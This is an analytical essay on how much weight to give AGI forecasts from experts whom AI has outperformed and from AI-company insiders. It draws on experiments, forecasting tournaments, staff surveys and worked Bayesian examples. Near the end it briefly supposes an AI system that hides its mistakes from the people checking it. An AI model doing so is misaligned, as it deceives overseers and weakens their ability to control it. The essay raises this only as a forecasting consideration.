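Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 online workers to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to guess the scores of either another person or an "AI system". Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who got feedback still expected the AI's abilities in the four subjects to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the real correlations were similar. This result is weaker because the researchers matched the AI's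 scores to the humans' by picking models separately for each subject, so participants who assumed that they were judging one system may have been judging several.

People also tend to judge AI by what humans find hard, a habit that affects experts in difficult fields most. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, against 67% for the average person, and was no more likely to solve the problems people found easy than the ones they found hard. Yet participants predicted that it would solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Seeing it solve a problem that most people get wrong also raised their estimate for another hard problem by roughly 13 points more than seeing it solve a very easy one.

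In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. People succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the researchers gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain black box. Seeing the AI outperform people on hard problems had apparently persuaded many participants that it was better at easy ones too.

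ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, but people made the error, not the model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a related error in how people predicted an AI's choices. Their guesses were closer to what humans chose than to what the AI chose.

Suppose a mathematician thinks research mathematics is about the hardest thing people do. She expects AI to master management, which she considers easier, in 2035 and mathematics in 2045, so she forecasts AGI for 2045. If AI then overtakes her in 2026, her AGI forecast should move to 2035, when she expects AI to master management. This ten-year change requires no spillover into her management forecast. But if she keeps ranking jobs by how hard humans find them, she will conclude that AI must already be able to do anything easier than mathematics, and forecast AGI for the following year. She could test this conclusion by watching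 an AI try to manage something. If it does badly, she should abandon her ranking.

### When the work is part of who you are

Many experts see themselves as good at their work, and a defeat threatens that self-image. They can protect it by rejecting the evidence, or by accepting it and deciding that the task never mattered. Either response would counteract the factors that make a defeat seem important.

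It is plausible that experts underreact to AI because it threatens their profession, but there is little direct evidence. The most relevant is a study by Nikhil Agarwal and others, described by Kovach and colleagues, in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own first impressions of an X-ray. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, who cite the same research, high-quality AI predictions did not make the radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. People who felt their profession was threatened might respond this way. But participants in the experiment with grammar and travel plans also moved only half as far as they should have, and none of their careers depended on spotting grammatical errors. Ordinary caution could explain both results.

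In studies of self-confidence, it is similarly hard to tell pride from sound judgement. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who thought they were better than an AI at detecting deception tended to depart further from its judgements, with a modest correlation of 0.34. Some may have been protecting their pride, but others may really have been better than the AI and therefore right to overrule it.

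Biswas and colleagues found that among people with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, those with more confidence in themselves were less likely to hand the task over to it. Ten extra points of self-confidence were associated with about 14% lower odds of doing so. A confident expert can therefore refuse to use an AI that she considers excellent, and colleagues who judge by her behaviour will underestimate how much her opinion of the AI has changed.

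Pride could also lead a defeated expert to exaggerate how general the AI is, because losing to a machine that is about to surpass everyone is less humiliating than losing to a narrow tool that happens to be good at your job. None of these studies tested this. A fair test of identity threat would show the same AI results to radiologists and to doctors in other specialties who know as much about AI, then compare how much each group changed its forecasts.

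Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers. Those who dealt with AI mostly judged its accuracy at small tasks, and often saw the right answer seconds later. None of the experiments asked an expert when AGI would arrive. An expert who forecasts AGI gets no such quick feedback, and she knows far more about her field than a volunteer knows about trivia. Experts may well err in the same direction, but it would be a mistake to correct an expert's forecast using the sizes of the errors in these experiments, such as "twice as much" or "half as far".

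### Five tests

If the size of a jump can't show whether it was justified, other things about it might. A change of mind is more likely to reflect evidence, and less likely to reflect salience, if it passes these tests:

1. **It is in proportion to the surprise.** This requires a forecast with a date on it from before the defeat. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives the likelihood ratio that the expert has in effect used, and she can then ask whether the event was really that much more likely under one hypothesis than the other.
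2. **It lasts.** A forecast that drifts back within months, with no new evidence, was probably a mood. Lasting for a year proves much less. By Malmendier and Nagel's estimates, the 2008 crash made up 6.7% of a 30-year-old's weighted experience the following year and still 3.8% ten years after that.
3. **Equally informed peers who didn't lose shift as much.** They have the same evidence without the shock. If they moved less, however, they may be the ones in error, as the students who neglected other groups' choices may have been.
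4. **It is largest for related tasks.** A beaten translator should revise her forecast for copy-editing more than her forecast for surgery.
5. **Later forecasts score better.** This is the most convincing test and the slowest. Suppose an expert moves all her forecasts about AI from 33% to 67%, and the events do happen two-thirds of the time. It would take about 30 independent questions before the improvement in her average Brier score was likely to stand out from luck. AGI is one question.

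No test is decisive alone. An expert who has always been too cautious may fail the comparison with her peers and still be right.

### Litt's bet

Daniel Litt, the number theorist who conceded his bet about AI-written papers, is a good case because he had put money on his earlier view. His change of mind implies a combined likelihood ratio of at least 57, which is large but built up over 17 months. Moving from even odds, which he had passed by February, to 95% takes a ratio of 19, and the evidence in between was AI's run of famous results from May to the start of August. The ratio is exactly 19 if he thought such a run was 76% likely in a world where AI would soon write top-level papers and 4% likely in a world where it wouldn't. Those probabilities are reasonable, so the change looks proportionate.

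It is too early to say whether the shift in forecasts will last. AI has kept producing major results since August, so the shift has not yet been tested by a period without new supporting evidence.

Litt is hard to compare with his peers, because many of the mathematicians who still saw AI as a helper gave their opinions in July, before the ten results. He was also closer to an informed onlooker than to someone AI had outperformed, since he lost a bet about AI but no model had beaten him to a theorem of his own. Salience is therefore less likely to have swayed him than Donald Knuth, whose own problem Claude solved.

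He does well on spillover, because he took the models' success as evidence about only part of mathematics and gave no date for AGI. He seems to have dropped a mistaken theory about what one excellent paper proves, which doesn't fit very well as either panic or a late response to evidence he had ignored.

His new forecast can't be scored yet. If an AI meets the terms of the bet by 2030, the new forecast of 95% will score 0.0025, while his old 25% would have scored 0.56. If none does, the new forecast will score 0.90 and the old one would have scored 0.06, so he has taken a real risk of being wrong in the other direction.

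### De Neufville's essay

Robert de Neufville never gave a probability, so his change of mind about AI forecasters is harder to measure. His view roughly followed the published scores, and the earlier scores suggest he hadn't been slow to change it. The professionals' lead grew until the spring of 2025, so anyone following the scores that July had little reason to expect parity within a year.

Most of de Neufville's peers reached much the same view. Superforecasters had expected AI to catch up early, and the Forecasting Research Institute also announced probable parity. Good Judgment was more sceptical, but it has a financial interest in human forecasters and de Neufville has one in AI forecasters, so neither is the disinterested peer that the comparison requires.

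He extended his conclusion about AI from mathematics to his own field, which would worry Biswas and colleagues. But this answered a general doubt about AI, and he didn't draw conclusions about every other profession.

His forecast can't be scored because "probably not insurmountable" has no date or number, so almost any result a year from now will fit it. He could still fix this by giving a probability that the ten best bots will beat the ten professionals by a clear margin in, say, summer 2027.

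## How much weight should forecasts from outperformed experts and insiders get?

Even if de Neufville gave that probability tomorrow, nobody could score it before the autumn of 2027. AGI forecasts will take much longer to score. Anyone who wants to use such forecasts now has to judge the forecasters by how similar people did on questions that have already resolved.

### Who has forecast AI well?

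In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on long-term threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Thirty-eight of its shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

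Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, including the olympiad, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

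After the olympiad result, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should favour the specialists' view of AI progress by 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. The other three measures add less evidence than they seem to, because all three tested language models and their results reflect the same surprise, that these models improved faster than expected.

In the trial of novices doing laboratory work, the order reversed, and virologists did worst. The 15 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues ranked most accurate included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If profession had made no difference, all 17 virologists would have missed the top 15 only about 1.5% of the time. The evidence from the main forecasts is weaker. A gap as large as the one between the virologists and everyone else would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time in forecasts for novices with AI, and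 about 18% of the time in forecasts for those without it.

One explanation is that the forecasts in the two studies required different kinds of knowledge. People who follow AI closely know how fast its test scores have been rising. A virologist knows how to grow cells but may never have watched an untrained person try it alone for eight weeks, and long practice can make the difficult steps feel easy. The superforecasters had no such practice and probably started from how often beginners succeed at hard tasks.

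Another explanation is that specialists expect more to happen. They gave the higher figure in both studies, which made them more accurate when AI exceeded expectations and less accurate when the novices fell short. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, shows the same tendency. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from late 2025, reports that experts tend to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagree.

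Even so, the experts' forecasts can be too low. In that survey, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this was five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than it looked.

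### Good on test scores, worse on the world

Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
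| Fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, except in cybersecurity. The forecasts of revenue and public concern were much further off. Revenue was nearly twice what the median forecaster expected, and public concern was about a third of what the median forecaster expected.

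Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have also been wrong, even when insiders were forecasting for their own employers. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of those surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce. A year later only 14% reported a reduction, yet 39% expected one in the following year.

The Epoch AI review is also little help in choosing between AGI forecasts. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines because they think tests are a poor guide to what AI can do outside them, not necessarily because they expect slow progress on tests. Two people can therefore agree on next year's scores but disagree by decades about AGI, and those scores won't show who is right.

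### What insiders know

Insiders, who work at frontier AI companies or have privileged access to their systems, have three advantages over other forecasters. They see new models early, they use AI all day, and many have long expected fast progress.

Early access can matter a great deal for a short time, but outsiders usually catch up. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, for example, was already testing models on virology while biologists were still making their forecasts. If insiders know about new abilities six months early, informed outsiders should reach the insiders' present view about six months later. A 20-year gap between their forecasts that persists from one model to the next must have another cause.

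Daily use gives insiders evidence that is harder to share. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. Someone who works there has seen how agents behave over months of real projects, which test scores can't show.

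Anthropic is unusual in having reorganised its work around AI, so its employees may underestimate how long a hospital or a tax office would take to do the same. But they can also see the obstacles more clearly than most people. According to Zhou's *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (2026), Anthropic's agents spend 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply.

The insiders' record of expecting fast progress is harder to judge. Demis Hassabis said his team was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and 20 months later an AI at OpenAI solved one. He was more accurate than the sceptics who thought it impossible, but anyone who always forecasts rapid progress will look accurate when progress is rapid. A record is more informative if it includes forecasts whose dates have passed, so that predictions of progress that didn't arrive in time also count.

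### Money and company culture

Insiders also have a financial interest. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. An employee who owns shares in such a company gains if investors believe AI will soon do much more of the world's work.

The effect of a financial interest on risk estimates is less obvious. A high estimate could bring regulation or put off customers, so an employee who says the company's product may be catastrophic is to some extent speaking against her own interest. But calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, so a reader can't correct for the financial interest by adjusting every insider's forecast in the same direction.

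Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic asks job candidates a blunt question about money, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is concerned that people are joining for the wrong reasons. Screening out people who mainly want to get rich may reduce one bias but strengthen another, since those who remain are more likely to have joined because they believe AI will soon transform the world.

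Colleagues who start out sharing that belief will then read the same internal results and discuss them with one another, so a thousand of them can agree without having reached the conclusion independently.

### Why 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of the public?

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions about AI (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

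The samples differed in ways that affect the size of the gap. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research, says that 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll, while 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the adults' 39% to between 31% and 34%.

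Because the two groups agree about the present, the gap between them isn't mainly due to the public failing to notice what AI can do. The staff may instead know more about how fast AI improves, having watched one model replace another. It is equally possible that they expected rapid progress before they were hired. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but Anthropic could by asking new employees the same question in their first week and again a year later.

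Sacher and colleagues also asked people about their own jobs. Over half of the Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with only 5% of American workers. Both groups could be right, since many Anthropic employees write software and many Americans drive, cook or care for people. Differences between jobs can't reconcile their answers to the Nobel question, because both groups were forecasting the same thing.

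When pollsters repeated the questions with a new sample of the public in late September, the figure for a Nobel-level discovery was 44%, up five percentage points in about a month. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes solution between the two polls. The rise is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. It may reflect outsiders catching up with insiders, but the pollsters didn't ask people to explain their answers.

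The general public is the wrong comparison for measuring what insiders know, because Anthropic's staff differ from most adults in education and in how closely they follow AI, not only in their access to new models. LEAP offers a better comparison. In its first three survey waves, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of people in the AI industry and those of computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. Not everyone in the industry sees unreleased models, so people at the frontier companies may still have an advantage. But the finding suggests that much of the gap in Anthropic's survey is between people who follow AI for a living and people who don't.

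The gap seems to run the other way on whether AI will be good for the world. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the American public is far more worried about AI than the experts Pew surveyed. People who expect less from AI can fear it more, so accepting the insiders' dates doesn't give a reader reason to accept their opinion of the danger.

### Whose change of mind makes the news?

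A mathematician who says AI has overturned her view of the future makes a better news story than one who lost to the same system and kept her forecast. Suppose AI outperforms 1,000 experts and 100 of them greatly shorten their AGI timelines. If the press covers one in five of those 100 but only one in 100 of the rest, readers will see 20 experts who changed their minds and nine who didn't. About 69% of the experts in the press will have changed their minds, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

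A reader who knew that converts were 20 times as likely to appear in published accounts could correct for it. Converts outnumber the others 20 to 9 in those accounts, and dividing the 20 by 20 gives 1 to 9, which is the true 10%. If converts were only five times as likely to appear, the same 29 accounts would imply that 31% had changed their minds. Nobody knows the real factor, and it may vary with the subject, since a famous expert who flatly denies that anything has changed also makes news.

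The best correction is a survey that chose its respondents before the event and reports everyone's answer. Where there are only interviews, a reader can look for people chosen for some other reason. For example, Understanding AI interviewed mathematicians at a congress, and many were still optimistic about their own work. A reader can also look up earlier statements by people who now say they have changed their minds, because some turn out to have been worried for years.

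Some people who are alarmed or excited by AI later go to work at AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman joined OpenAI's safety team after writing about extinction. Carlsmith (2025) describes a similar move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. At Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he had led a team that investigated how soon powerful AI would arrive and how bad it might be. He went to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. His concern about AI came before the job, so it should not be counted as something he learned there.

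Moves like these can widen the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outside researchers (20%) expect AGI by 2030, as do 50 of the 100 people at an AI company (50%). If the company then hires 100 of the outsiders who expect AGI by 2030, the share falls to 11% outside and rises to 75% inside. A newspaper could report that insiders are becoming more convinced and outsiders more sceptical, although all 1,100 people believe what they did before.

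### Twenty experts and one event

Even a survey free of these problems can mislead a reader who judges a forecast by how many experts agree with it. The average of many forecasts is usually better than a single forecast because individual errors partly cancel, but averaging doesn't remove errors that all the forecasters share.

Suppose that *n* equally accurate forecasters make errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average forecast is then

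σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/n. The group is therefore as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty people whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 count as 20/12.4, or about 1.6, independent forecasters. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here, so a thousand more forecasters of the same kind would add only about 0.05. One forecaster whose errors were independent of theirs, perhaps from another field with different sources, would add 1.

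Suppose 20 mathematicians raised their forecasts of AGI after reading about the Riemann proof. They would all have relied on the same announcement and the same account of how Alpöge and Claude had worked together. If Alpöge's guidance mattered more than that account suggests, all 20 would have made the same error of overestimating what Claude can do alone.

Treating the mathematicians' testimonies as independent greatly overstates the evidence. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying the 20 ratios gives more than 3,300, which would raise a reader's probability of AGI within ten years from 20% to 99.9%. If the 20 testimonies are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, the combined ratio is 1.5 to the power of 1.6, or about 1.9, and the probability rises to 32%.

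The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI forecasts yet, because no AGI date has been settled. The underestimates in the 2022 tournament suggest that forecasters can share errors about AI widely. But the middle half of the biosecurity forecasters' risk estimates spanned a 200-fold range, so individual differences can also be large, and averaging helps more when they are large.

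The formula also leaves out what the reader already knows. If she raised her own forecast when she heard about the proof, the mathematicians' reaction is partly evidence she has already counted. She should ask what else they learned, such as whether the argument contained an idea that surprised them.

### Working through a forecast

Suppose an official puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%. She then learns that an AI system has outperformed 20 radiologists at reading scans, and that their median forecast for the same event is now 50%.

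She should begin by asking what they said before. Suppose a survey from the previous year shows that their median was 20%. Moving from 20% to 50% raises their odds from 0.25 to 1, so they have treated their defeat as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they had already said 45% a year ago, the defeat would have changed their forecast very little, and she would need to ask why they said 45%.

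When an AI system has outperformed radiologists, a layperson should give the most weight to what they say about scans, because they can recognise a subtle mistake or an unusually good diagnosis that she would miss. If they tell her that the system is better than most of their colleagues, she can more or less adopt their view. She should be more careful with their forecast of when hospitals will stop hiring radiologists, since that depends on budgets, law and patients.

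She has to judge the AGI question separately. She estimates that a defeat like this was 80% likely if AGI is within ten years and 60% likely if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Counting the defeat once raises her probability of AGI within ten years from 20% to 25%.

The radiologists went much further, and they may have noticed something she missed. She gives each one's extra confidence a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 because reading scans is poor preparation for forecasting AGI. The 20 radiologists took part in the same trial, so she assumes a correlation of 0.6 and counts them as 1.6 independent forecasters. Her forecast rises to 28%. It would have risen to 69% if she had treated all 20 as independent.

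Next she looks at their forecasting record. If the same radiologists had forecast several AI results over the past few years more accurately than other experts, she might raise the ratio from 1.1 to 1.3, which would give 34%. A good record on medical AI alone would justify a smaller increase than one across many fields.

She thinks AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so her overall estimate of the danger rises from 2% to 2.8% only because AGI now seems more likely to arrive within the ten years. If the radiologists say the 10% should be 30%, she should ask what they saw. It is relevant to whether humans can control AI if the system hid its mistakes from the people checking it, but if it only read scans very well, she has no reason to change the 10%.

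### What if discounting them is the mistake?

A critic could fairly say that this caution has a poor record. In 2022 the specialists underestimated AI progress and the generalists underestimated it more, so discounting the specialists as the more excited group would have made a reader's estimate worse. Experts whom AI has just outperformed may also know something they can't yet express in a form the official would accept. If AGI is close, it could arrive while she is still waiting for them to build a track record.

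Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, which is a good reason to change the numbers in the example. If the official had started at 30% for that reason, the same evidence would have raised her forecast to 40%. If she had still started at 20% but assumed a correlation of only 0.1, the radiologists would have counted as about seven people and her forecast would have been 39%. Neither change would justify treating one trial as 20 separate discoveries. Past underestimates of test scores are also weaker evidence about AGI, because AGI depends partly on the kind of practical work for which forecasts have been both too high and too low.

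The critic is right that discounting only the alarmed experts would be unfair. Twenty radiologists who were outperformed by AI and still insist that AGI is a century away also share training and sources, and they have a stake in their profession's future. If their errors are just as strongly correlated, their combined forecasts should also get only as much weight as those of 1.6 independent forecasters.
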